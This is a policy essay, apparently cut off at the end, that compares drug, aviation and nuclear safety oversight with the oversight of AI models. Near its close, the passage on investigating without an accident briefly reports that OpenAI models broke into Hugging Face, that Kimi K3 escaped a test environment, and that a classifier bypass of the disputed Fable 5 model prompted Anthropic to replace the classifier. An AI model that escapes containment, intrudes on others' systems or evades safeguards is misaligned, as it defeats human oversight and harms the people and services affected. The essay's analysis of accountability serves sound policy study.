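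They had grounds for the second worry. The White House repeatedly announced price cuts by drug companies along with vouchers for the same companies. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to lower the prices of their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush vouchers through in time for Trump's news conference, people involved told Perrone.

The program also moved decisions up the hierarchy. Perrone's sources said that a committee of senior officials voted on approvals and that the scientists who had reviewed the data had no vote. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) relays a different account from the agency, in which review teams made independent recommendations, a council discussed them with senior leaders, and the relevant FDA center made the final decision under the usual legal standard.

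George Tidmarsh, then head of the drug center, declined to sign approvals under the program because of doubts about its legality, and so did Sara Brenner, the principal deputy commissioner, according to people with direct knowledge of the matter. Whoever signs an approval certifies that the drug meets the legal standard and may have to answer for it in an investigation or a lawsuit. The refusals did not stop the program, because a third official agreed to sign, but they made it harder for senior officials to pass off their decision as the staff's. AI testing bodies could easily adopt a similar requirement by having a named scientist sign each finding.

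The speed is harder to judge. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School told Perrone that reviews this short had no scientific precedent and that the FDA lacked the resources to do them properly. Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*, quotes Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, who called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", although he also saw merits in the program. The Pfizer decision was faster, but it was an emergency authorization for one product that had the whole agency's attention. The voucher reviews led to full approvals and took place after a fifth of the drug center's staff had left within a year. Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes the program, says the FDA as a whole lost 3,859 employees in 2025 and 473 in 2026.

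Reviewers normally spend 60 days checking that an application is complete before they begin reviewing it. Lilly wanted this done in one week for its obesity pill, and the two sides settled on two weeks. A person involved told Perrone that important chemistry data seemed to be missing, and that a senior official said it was acceptable to overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

McGovern reports that by November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. These approvals are limited evidence for fast reviews, because staff deliberately picked some of the early drugs for being easy to assess. Safety problems can also take years to appear, and the agency's list, FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, dates the first approval to 9 December 2025. Vioxx was on sale for five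 years before it was withdrawn. Reviewers could still slow the process. Reuters reported in January that the FDA had delayed two of the reviews, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death.

Makary lost his own dispute with the White House and resigned on 12 May 2026, after pressure to authorize fruit-flavored e-cigarettes. Jewett (2026) reports in *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* that he had told people close to him he could not in good conscience approve them because they appeal to the young. The administration authorized them anyway. When Sebelius overruled Hamburg, both women publicly explained their positions on the same day, whereas Makary's objection reached the public through unnamed sources. Trump said only that Makary "was having some difficulty".

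Makary had weakened some of the procedures that protect the agency's scientists. Michigan Public's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026) reports that the FDA removed long-standing warnings from some hormone therapies without convening an advisory committee, a process Makary called "bureaucratic, long, often conflicted and very expensive". Early in 2026 the agency refused to consider Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, citing a study's design, and reversed itself within days. Drug companies, which usually complain that the FDA is too strict, complained that they could not predict what it would do.

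After he left, the voucher program stalled. According to McGovern, Reuters reported on 12 November that the FDA had shelved it and that career scientists again controlled the timetable for the remaining drugs, although the health department insists that the program continues. Dan Troy, a former chief lawyer of the FDA, had told Perrone that the program might not last because no law or regulation set it out. Measures that make the agency more open have the same weakness. Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA also seems to have stopped publishing its letters telling companies why it has turned down a drug.

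The Senate provided a firmer check. In August Trump nominated Heidi Overton, a top White House aide, as FDA commissioner (WTOP News, *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide*, 2026). The White House withdrew the nomination in November after her views on vaccines, abortion drugs and flavored vapes cost her crucial votes (Gardner, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, 2026). The director of CAISI needs no Senate vote, so when the White House wanted Collin Burns gone after four days, it did not need Congress to accept his successor.

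## Aviation: the 737 MAX grounding and the separate accident investigator

When an approved drug turns out to be dangerous, the FDA has to judge its own decision to approve it. American aviation divides those jobs between two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, certifies aircraft and can ground them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, including the FAA's part in them, but cannot order anyone to act on its findings.

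### Company employees who certify for the government

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, the FAA must find that its design meets published safety standards. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers' employees. The manufacturer still pays these employees, but they act for the FAA when they examine tests and decide whether parts of the design comply. The FAA is supposed to review the riskiest parts of their work, and it remains responsible for the final certificate.

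Delegating certification work to manufacturers is practical because their engineers know the aircraft best. Regulators in other countries do it too. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA meant to delegate routine checks and review new or safety-critical features itself. But on the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design, Boeing's share rose from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before certification. In a Boeing survey that month, 39 percent of the employees acting for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure".

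Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. However, the figures on delegation come from the Transportation Department's inspector general, and the survey was Boeing's own.

The most important feature was software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. In 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, a delay that could have destroyed a real aircraft. FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents but could find no record of having told the FAA.

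Boeing employees acting for the FAA reported some safety problems to the company but not to the agency, because no rule required them to. AI testing bodies also rely heavily on developers' own results, so they would need a rule requiring such reporting.

After the first crash, FAA staff reviewed Boeing's work on MCAS and concluded in a draft that it had complied with the regulations. The finding may have been correct, but compliance did not make the plane safe. An AI model could likewise pass every required test and still be dangerous if the tests leave out the feature that later causes harm.

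### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing all 189 people on board. About a week later, the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to handle the failure. On 3 December, FAA staff estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its lifetime, with over 2,900 deaths. They expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft and fly for about 30 years.

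The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. A rough calculation shows why that could have seemed reasonable. Spread evenly over the fleet's life, the predicted crashes come to

15 / (4,800 × 30) ≈ 1 per 10,000 aircraft-years.

About 350 aircraft flying for the seven months until July would have totaled about 200 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix would have been about 2 percent. That is a high risk for an airliner, but an official could still have believed the fix would come in time.

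The second crash came 97 days after the estimate. The crash alone does not prove the estimate wrong, because events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen. But the estimate relied on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to MCAS. If the true figure had been one in ten, the chance of a crash before July would have been closer to 20 percent. Boeing had a simulator result suggesting that the assumption was too optimistic, but the FAA apparently did not have that result.

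The estimate went to a review board in the FAA's Seattle office, and the public learned of it a year later at a congressional hearing. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details, and the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had seen the analysis. It is unclear whether any senior official rejected the warning or whether it never reached them.

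### Four days in March 2019

The FAA was slower than most large aviation regulators to act after the second crash:

- Sunday 10 March: An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.
- Monday 11 March: The FAA told other countries that the aircraft could keep flying, because it had no data from which to draw conclusions. It received preliminary flight data that day but had trouble interpreting it, AVweb reports.
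- Tuesday 12 March: By now China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and other countries had grounded the aircraft. An FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk at over 13 times the agency's guideline, according to *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. That evening the acting head of the FAA, Daniel Elwell, announced that he saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
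- Wednesday 13 March: Canada grounded the aircraft. A few hours later the United States did the same.

Boeing supplied much of the evidence that changed the FAA's position. On Wednesday morning, Boeing staff showed Bahrami an overlay of the two aircraft's flight paths, which matched closely. They also told him about a part from the wreckage showing that the wing flaps had been retracted, the setting in which MCAS operates. Bahrami then went to Elwell's office and told him to ground the fleet. Skift's *The Ethiopian Boeing 737 Max Crash* (2019) reports that Boeing and the satellite company Aireon had refined the tracking data, work the FAA said it could not do itself.

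In this case the manufacturer handed over evidence against its own product and publicly supported the grounding, but the FAA could not have known in advance that it would. A regulator that cannot analyse the data itself depends on the company's engineers to do so honestly and quickly.

An FAA official told the inspector general that the engineer's draft implied a 25 percent chance of another accident within 60 days if nothing changed. MarketBeat's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) adds that individual engineers in Seattle had recommended a grounding because the crashes looked alike. The headline is a little too strong, because the inspector general's review of emails supported officials' account that they were waiting for better data, and the 25 percent figure came from one person's preliminary work. According to KTVZ (2023), the inspector general's report found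 that the FAA's delay "aligned with its typical processes" but called those processes "outdated".

Elwell complained that the countries grounding the aircraft had given him no data to justify it. He was probably right, but they were applying a different rule. The FAA wanted evidence that the aircraft was dangerous before grounding it, while the other countries wanted evidence that a new model with two similar crashes in five months was safe before letting it fly. With so little data, the choice of rule largely decided the outcome. The same is true of a disputed AI model in its first few days, which is another reason to set the rule in advance, as the FDA did with its vaccine standard.

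### The return to service and foreign second opinions

In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that a fix might take "six weeks-ish". The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, 20 months after imposing it.

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) describes how the agency worked with foreign regulators and independent panels to identify seven safety issues behind the accidents. Boeing rewrote the software to use both flight computers at once. But in January 2020 the updated computers failed to start properly on a test aircraft, a fault that simulator tests had not found. The FAA also made Boeing separate bundles of wires that were too close together. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to make the required changes, test the sensors and fly it once without passengers, and its pilots needed new training. Because these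 conditions were public, airlines knew exactly what they had to do.

Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, drawing on whistleblowers, concluded that even during this long review Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests. The tests measured how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure, and an earlier assumption about that reaction time had proved wrong. The FAA replied that the staff's report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

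Foreign regulators provided a check on both organisations. They had usually accepted the FAA's certification of American aircraft with a limited review of their own. This time Canadian and European officials tested the aircraft themselves and set extra conditions, such as letting pilots silence a false stall alarm. Brazil cleared the 737 MAX about a week after the FAA did. Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021, and China in December 2021.

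These second opinions mattered because each country could keep the aircraft out of its own airspace, whereas UK AISI depends on American developers for early access to their models. Foreign regulators have interests too. Europe is home to Boeing's main competitor, Airbus, and China approved the aircraft during trade disputes with Washington. But it is hard to believe that several regulators with different interests all cleared the same aircraft to please Boeing.

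### The door-plug grounding

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as the plane climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day, and on 24 January it approved an inspection procedure that let them return to service one by one.

The FAA thus acted faster after an accident that killed nobody than it had after two crashes that killed 346 people. It had learned from the criticism of 2019, but the problem was also much easier to define. The aircraft had a hole in its side, and mechanics could check whether the same panels on other aircraft had their bolts. Once the inspection procedure was ready, an unnecessary grounding would have kept each aircraft out of service for some hours. In 2019, mechanics could not clear an aircraft by inspecting it, because every 737 MAX had the same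 flawed MCAS software.

AI models resemble the 737 MAX in that every customer uses the same software. Even so, the controls on Fable 5 lasted no longer than the 18-day door-plug grounding, but the FAA, unlike Commerce, published the steps required to lift its grounding: inspecting bolts, tracks and fittings, tightening fasteners and repairing any damage.

The FAA let the aircraft fly again long before anyone had fully explained the accident. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NTSB members met to hear the results of their investigation 17 months after the accident. They blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Workers had removed the panel and put it back without its four key bolts. NTSB's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* explains that nobody recorded the work, so no inspector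 checked it. Investigators never found out who had done the work.

The FAA could act within a day because it did not have to explain the accident first. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way, imposing a short restriction based on preliminary evidence while a separate body worked out whether the restriction had been justified.

### An investigator outside the department

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 inside the new Transportation Department. The board made its own findings but depended on the department for money and administrative support, even though it often had to criticise the department's agencies, above all the FAA. Congress moved the board out of the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government.

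The president appoints the board's five members, with the Senate's consent, for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the president can remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in 2025 he dismissed one without publicly giving any of these reasons.

Manufacturers take part in investigations through the board's "party system". The board has only about 400 employees, so it asks the companies and agencies involved in an accident to lend it technical experts. After the door-plug accident, for example, Boeing engineers helped establish how the panel worked and what had happened to it. NTSB staff lead each working group. The companies can check the factual record and submit proposed conclusions, but they cannot send lawyers and have no part in the board's analysis or its vote on the cause.

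The NTSB can punish parties that break its rules. In June 2024 a Boeing executive gave journalists unpublished details of the door-plug investigation and offered an opinion on the cause. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information investigators were gathering. It could do this without seriously weakening the inquiry because it still had its own staff and subpoena power. CAISI and UK AISI would find it much harder to discipline a developer, because they need its permission to test an unreleased model.

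Another rule makes it easier for companies to cooperate. People suing for damages cannot use the board's conclusions as evidence in court, although they can use much of the factual record. Companies that help investigators are therefore less likely to strengthen lawsuits against themselves.

The board normally publishes a preliminary report, which gives facts without naming a cause, about a month after a major accident, and a final report after one to two years. Investigators in other countries do much the same. According to a briefing paper from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), Indonesia published its preliminary report on the Lion Air crash 29 days after the accident, before divers had recovered the cockpit voice recorder, and the report contained no analysis.

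A preliminary report in this style would suit an AI dispute because both sides would have to argue from the same numbers before anyone ruled on whether the model was too dangerous to sell.

### Recommendations that agencies can refuse

The NTSB's main tool is the safety recommendation. The Transportation Department must answer each one in writing within 90 days. It can refuse, but it must give detailed reasons. The board publishes each recommendation and its progress. The Army and private companies have no such duty to answer, though they usually do.

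The FAA's power to refuse the board's recommendations has sometimes had terrible results. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 over Ontario, and the board recommended changes to the door. The FAA did not order them and instead let the manufacturer arrange a fix with the airlines. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

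There are still good reasons to let the FAA decide. The board doesn't have to weigh the cost of its recommendations or deal with their side effects. If it could issue orders, it would have a stake in defending them after the next accident, which is the conflict Congress wanted to avoid. The published record discourages the FAA from refusing recommendations, because a later investigation can cite its refusals, but CAISI's advice leaves no such record.

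### Claims about the Washington collision

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The next morning President Trump told reporters that nobody knew the cause, "but we have some very strong opinions and ideas". Most were about the hiring of air traffic controllers under his Democratic predecessors. When a reporter asked whether diversity hiring had caused the crash, he answered, "It just could have been" (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on the Collision of a United States Army Helicopter*). When pressed for evidence, he cited his "common sense" (Gomez Licon, 2025, *Trump blames DEI for D.C. plane crash without citing evidence*, Associated Press).

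The claim became government policy the same day. In his *Memorandum on Immediate Assessment of Aviation Safety* (2025), Trump linked the accident to "problematic and likely illegal decisions" on FAA hiring. He ordered officials to review four years of hiring decisions and replace anyone who did not meet the standards.

The board held its meeting on the cause on 27 January 2026, two days before the anniversary. Its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress the analysis, and NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the official cause. Some of the president's remarks held up better than others:

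| Trump's remarks, 30 January 2025 | The board's conclusions, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower hiring standards for controllers may have caused the crash | All the controllers on duty in the tower were certified, qualified and current; the board ruled this out as a factor |
| The helicopter should not have been at the jet's height | The crew flew above the route's maximum altitude, partly because the Army had not made pilots aware of possible altimeter errors |
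| The helicopter crew had a clear view and should have avoided the jet | The crew failed to keep clear, but the air traffic system relied too much on pilots seeing other aircraft |
| The controller told the helicopter to "follow him in" | The controller told it to pass behind the jet, but the crew probably never heard those words because a microphone key in the helicopter blocked them |

The first cause the board listed was the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route too close to the path of landing aircraft. The FAA had also failed to review the route properly and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The board listed the agency's neglect of earlier NTSB recommendations as a contributing factor. "For years, no one listened," Homendy said at the meeting, KTVZ reports.

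The board also contradicted an explanation popular on the other side of politics, that a shortage of controllers was to blame. The tower was below its staffing target, but it had enough people that night to give helicopters their own controller. A supervisor had chosen to leave one person handling both helicopters and airliners.

Nobody appears to have made the board soften these conclusions, even though they faulted two parts of the president's government and did not support his first explanation. However, the case is an easier test than it looks, because the FAA had made its worst mistakes over many years, mostly under other presidents, and the administration could accept the report without taking much of the blame. The Justice Department had also admitted in court in December 2025 that federal negligence contributed to the crash.

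The president's early claims still had consequences that the report could not undo, because the hiring review began a year before the board announced the cause. An investigator can stop a political explanation from becoming the official finding, but officials may act on that explanation before the investigation ends.

The board acted on the immediate danger before it finished its final report. On 11 March 2025, 41 days after the collision, it urgently recommended closing part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway involved. The transportation secretary accepted the recommendation that day. Radar and flight data were enough for investigators to see that the route was unsafe. The full investigation took a year and produced 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA.

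### Investigating without an accident

An accident gives investigators a definite event and physical evidence. Parties who disagree about why two aircraft collided still agree that they did. The cockpit recorder let the NTSB work out which words the helicopter crew had missed. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, no one had shown that the model had harmed anybody, and the dispute was about what attackers might do with it later. The FAA's risk estimate of December 2018 is a closer comparison than any NTSB report because it was also a forecast. It went wrong because of an untested assumption about people.

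Forecasts about AI are even harder to make. The FAA could draw on decades of records about pilots and aircraft, but nobody has comparable records of what attackers achieve with a new kind of model.

AI investigators have an easier job in one respect, because they can run the same prompt hundreds of times on several models, while the NTSB cannot repeat a crash with a different pilot. To do this, they need the model and its safeguards exactly as they were when the dispute began. Anthropic replaced a classifier during the Fable 5 dispute, which could have made the original bypass impossible to reproduce if nobody had kept the old version. A rule requiring developers to keep a copy of the model and safeguards, along with the relevant logs, would preserve evidence for investigators, as crash-proof flight recorders do in aviation.

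The board's normal timetable would be too slow for most deployment disputes, since developers replace their models within months. A late finding could still influence the next decision, as the NTSB's recommendations do, but it would not help a developer whose product was off the market.

The NTSB model fits AI accidents better than disputes about release. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August. Both events left logs, and an outside investigator could have examined what happened without predicting anything. No American agency has the job of investigating AI accidents, and the companies involved mostly decide what the public learns.

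## Nuclear safety: the Davis-Besse shutdown and the boards that advise in public

In 1974, as Congress was moving the NTSB out of the Transportation Department, it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power for 20 years. In 1988 it created an advisory board to monitor safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants. Both reforms gave safety officials more legal independence than CAISI has, so they are a good test of how much that independence matters.

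### Promotion and policing

The Atomic Energy Commission had to build up a nuclear power industry and also decide whether its reactors were safe, and these duties conflicted. In 1965, for example, the commission chose not to publish new estimates of the harm from a major reactor accident, which included up to 45,000 deaths. The public did not see them until 1973. By then, supporters and opponents of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not do both jobs.

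Congress gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the promotion of nuclear power to another agency, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977.

Japan kept the two jobs together for much longer. Its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, an independent inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in July 2012 that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but the regulator did not order the company to prepare for one.

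Japan replaced the agency in 2012 with a separate Nuclear Regulation Authority. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault under it. The government wanted more reactors running, so the refusal is some evidence that the separation worked, although stricter safety rules and the memory of Fukushima probably helped too.

CAISI has a milder form of the same conflict because it sits inside a department that promotes American business. Moving it elsewhere would remove that conflict but not every pressure to be lenient. The NRC had been a separate agency for almost 27 years when it settled for a later reactor shutdown than its staff had sought.

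### The order that the NRC never issued

Davis-Besse is a nuclear power plant in Ohio, run in 2001 by the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company. Control rods, which regulate the plant's power, enter the reactor through metal tubes, called nozzles, in its steel lid. Early that year, inspectors at another plant found cracks running around such nozzles. If a crack went far enough around, the pressure inside the reactor could eject the nozzle and let cooling water escape.

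On 3 August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, or to explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the nozzles meant shutting down the reactor. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, inspectors had already found cracks at every other American plant like Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy wanted to keep Davis-Besse running until a refueling stop at the end of March 2002.

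NRC staff drafted an order to close the reactor by 31 December and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later, the head of the NRC's reactor office accepted a compromise that let FirstEnergy run the plant until 16 February if it took extra precautions, such as adding an operator to the control room.

The plant shut down on that date, and on 7 March workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten about six inches into the steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called this the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 (GAO, 2004). An NRC analysis later put the chance of damage to the reactor core in the year before the shutdown at about 6 in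 1,000, from the cavity and the plant's other faults combined.

### The inspector general and the NRC's reply

The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported on the decision on 30 December 2002. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied nine days later as the agency's chairman, on behalf of all the commissioners:

| Inspector general's finding | NRC's reply |
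|---|---|
| A wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown drove much of the decision | Wrong: expert staff had unanimously agreed that running until 16 February raised no significant safety concern |
| Staff had picked 31 December for practical reasons and then struggled to defend it on safety grounds | Misleading: the August notice had always allowed a later date if the owner could justify it |
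| The NRC seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal test was reasonable assurance of safety | Wrong: issuing the order would not have required absolute proof |
| The head of the reactor office said he had never meant to issue the order because he lacked legal grounds, yet the NRC's lawyers had approved it | No senior official remembered him raising such doubts, and the NRC would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date |
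| Staff did not record the reasons for the decision or fully understand the extra precautions | Partly right |

Meserve had a good argument about the cracks. The inspection found cracks of the type and size that NRC staff had predicted, and none was an immediate danger. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to judge the staff by corrosion they had not known about.

But inspections are partly meant to find faults that nobody has predicted, and one at the end of December would probably have found the cavity several weeks sooner. The staff's unanimity is also less reassuring because all the relevant offices had approved the draft order only days earlier. It is hard to check what changed their minds, because the written explanation that Meserve cited is dated 3 December 2002, a year after the decision and nine months after workers found the cavity.

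FirstEnergy had also given the NRC some false information. In January 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the agency to keep the plant running past 31 December 2001, and it agreed to pay $28 million.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) also found that the NRC had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down. The agency used its guidance on license changes instead, and did not always follow it. The NRC (2004) complained that a draft of the report was unbalanced. The agency's own review team had already made 51 recommendations for it, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

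As with the 737 MAX, the outcome at Davis-Besse depended largely on which side had to prove its case. The burden was on the regulator's staff at Davis-Besse and on the developer in the Fable 5 dispute.

No president or cabinet secretary seems to have pressured the NRC over Davis-Besse, so the commissioners' legal independence was of little use. The pressure came from the cost of a shutdown and from the agency's own performance goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" on companies. The inspector general was more useful. Meserve told him that he had done "a significant disservice" by releasing the report, but Meserve also answered every finding in writing, so outsiders can still compare the two accounts.

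### A board that can only advise

After the split of 1974, nuclear weapons plants still had no outside regulator. The energy secretary both operates and regulates them, according to *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a presentation by an Energy Department official. By the 1980s, accidents at civilian reactors had made lawmakers doubt that the department could police its own sites.

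Congress therefore created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) outside the department. The Board has about 110 staff and oversees roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). As with the NTSB, the president and the Senate choose its five members, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Board cannot make rules, issue orders or impose penalties.

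It can, however, make the energy secretary answer it in public. U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. The Board sends the secretary a draft recommendation with its evidence, and the secretary has 30 days to comment.
2. The Board publishes the final version.
3. The secretary must accept or reject it in writing within 45 days and publish the answer. The Board can allow up to 45 days more.
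4. If the secretary rejects any part, the Board repeats or revises its recommendation. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
5. If the secretary accepts, the department has 90 days to write a plan and normally a year to carry it out.

If the Board sees an imminent or severe threat, it also sends its recommendation to the president, who decides. The Board must promptly publish the recommendation, and the president must promptly tell Congress the decision and the reasons for it. Classified information stays secret in either procedure.

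The NTSB has a similar right to an answer from the Transportation Department, but here a secretary who wants to ignore the experts' advice has to reject it twice.

The ordinary procedure would be much too slow for an AI dispute. A rejection can take more than three months from the first draft, whereas the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The emergency procedure would suit such a dispute better, although its deadline for the president, "promptly", is weak.

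Even after accepting a recommendation, the department may not finish the work. In April 2026 the DNFSB (2026) was still asking how it would complete what it owed on earlier recommendations. The Board has also caused some of its own problems. GAO says that reviews in 2018 attributed poor morale and doubts about the Board's effectiveness to a "divisive and dysfunctional relationship" among the members.

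### The fight over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that limited what the Board could see. It excluded facilities that the department considered not hazardous enough to threaten people outside the site, and it let officials withhold unfinished documents. Congress responded in December 2019 by changing the Board's right from "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of a facility's hazard category. In 2022 the department and the Board signed an agreement on how access would work.

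The agreement held for about four years. Outsiders can see when it broke down because the Board must report to Congress every six months on which of its written requests the energy secretary has refused. For the first half of 2025, Summers (2025), then the acting chairman, reported no refusals. For the second half, the DNFSB (2026) again listed no formal refusals but complained of delays. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*, there were eight refusals in the first half of 2026, and some ended access that the Board's staff had long had.

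On 29 January 2026, for example, the department's nuclear weapons agency stopped sending the Board's staff regular reports from its Nevada site without telling them, the DNFSB (2026) told Congress in July. Board staff tied a series of refusals in Nevada to a memo that senior department officials issued on 10 March, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). The law lets the energy secretary refuse some requests, but only by a formal decision. In April the Board had to ask for either the information or such a decision.

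ExchangeMonitor reports that the refusals kept the Board from reviewing the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives from stray current at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. The Board's chair also told Congress that the department had withheld schedules of highly hazardous work (Neugeboren, 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

Congress gave the Board about as strong a right to information as a statute can, and officials still withheld information from it. The regular list of refusals at least made the problem visible. By contrast, when UK AISI lost early access to American models in September 2026, the public learned of it only because journalists found out.

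### Empty seats

A president can also weaken the Board by not filling its seats. The Board needs a quorum of three members to make formal decisions, and it fell below that number in January 2025. Only one member was left when Summers's term ended on 18 October 2025, according to *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025). The following August, Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *DOE Again Denies Access to DNFSB at Nuclear Weapons Facilities* was still urging people to demand new appointments.

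GAO explains that after a year without a quorum, the Board can no longer issue formal recommendations. It reached that point in January 2026. The law still requires the secretary to accept or reject the Board's recommendations in public, but the secretary now has no new ones to answer. As of September 2025, the Board's latest recommendation dated from January 2024.

The Board also lacked a quorum under President Biden, from October 2023 to July 2024, and has not had all five members since 2017. Its last two members each waited more than a year for nomination and confirmation. It is unclear whether the present vacancies are deliberate.

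The Board could still publish unwelcome findings shortly before it lost its second-to-last member. On 10 October 2025 it reported that the safety case for the Los Alamos plant that makes plutonium cores for warheads rested partly on assumptions nobody could verify, and that the department was putting new production capacity ahead of safety work. But in July 2026 the Board suspended many of its routine public reports, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026), though it is not clear why.

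### Deadlines for the NRC

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep existing reactors running within a year. The NRC also had to rewrite its regulations, with proposals due within nine months and final rules within 18 months.

According to a letter from two senior Democrats, which the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, the work involves 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. In July 2026, well after the nine-month deadline, the NRC proposed replacing its requirement that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined thresholds.

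Faster reviews can still be careful. The NRC's staff finished their safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 they had scheduled. But the order sets the same limit for every type of reactor, so reviewers get no more time for a completely new design than for a familiar one. If the FDA's experience is a guide, many decisions will come just before the deadline.

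The two Democrats also asked for every formal dissent that NRC staff had filed against the changes, along with the managers' responses. NRC employees can put a disagreement on record through two procedures. CAISI does not seem to have a published equivalent, so Congress might not know what to ask for if CAISI's testers disagreed with the official account of a model.

### Dismissals in 2025

In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, the vice chairman of the NTSB, and in June he removed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had chaired the agency under Biden. Both were Democrats. Hanson had the same legal protection against dismissal as NTSB members, and the White House publicly gave no legally accepted reason for removing either man. After Hanson's dismissal, a spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction.

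These were two cases among many. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Trump dismissed dozens of officials with this kind of protection, and members of at least eight agencies sued. In January 2025 he also dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A protected official can sue, but the case may take a year or more, and the official is usually out of office in the meantime.

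### Trump v. Slaughter

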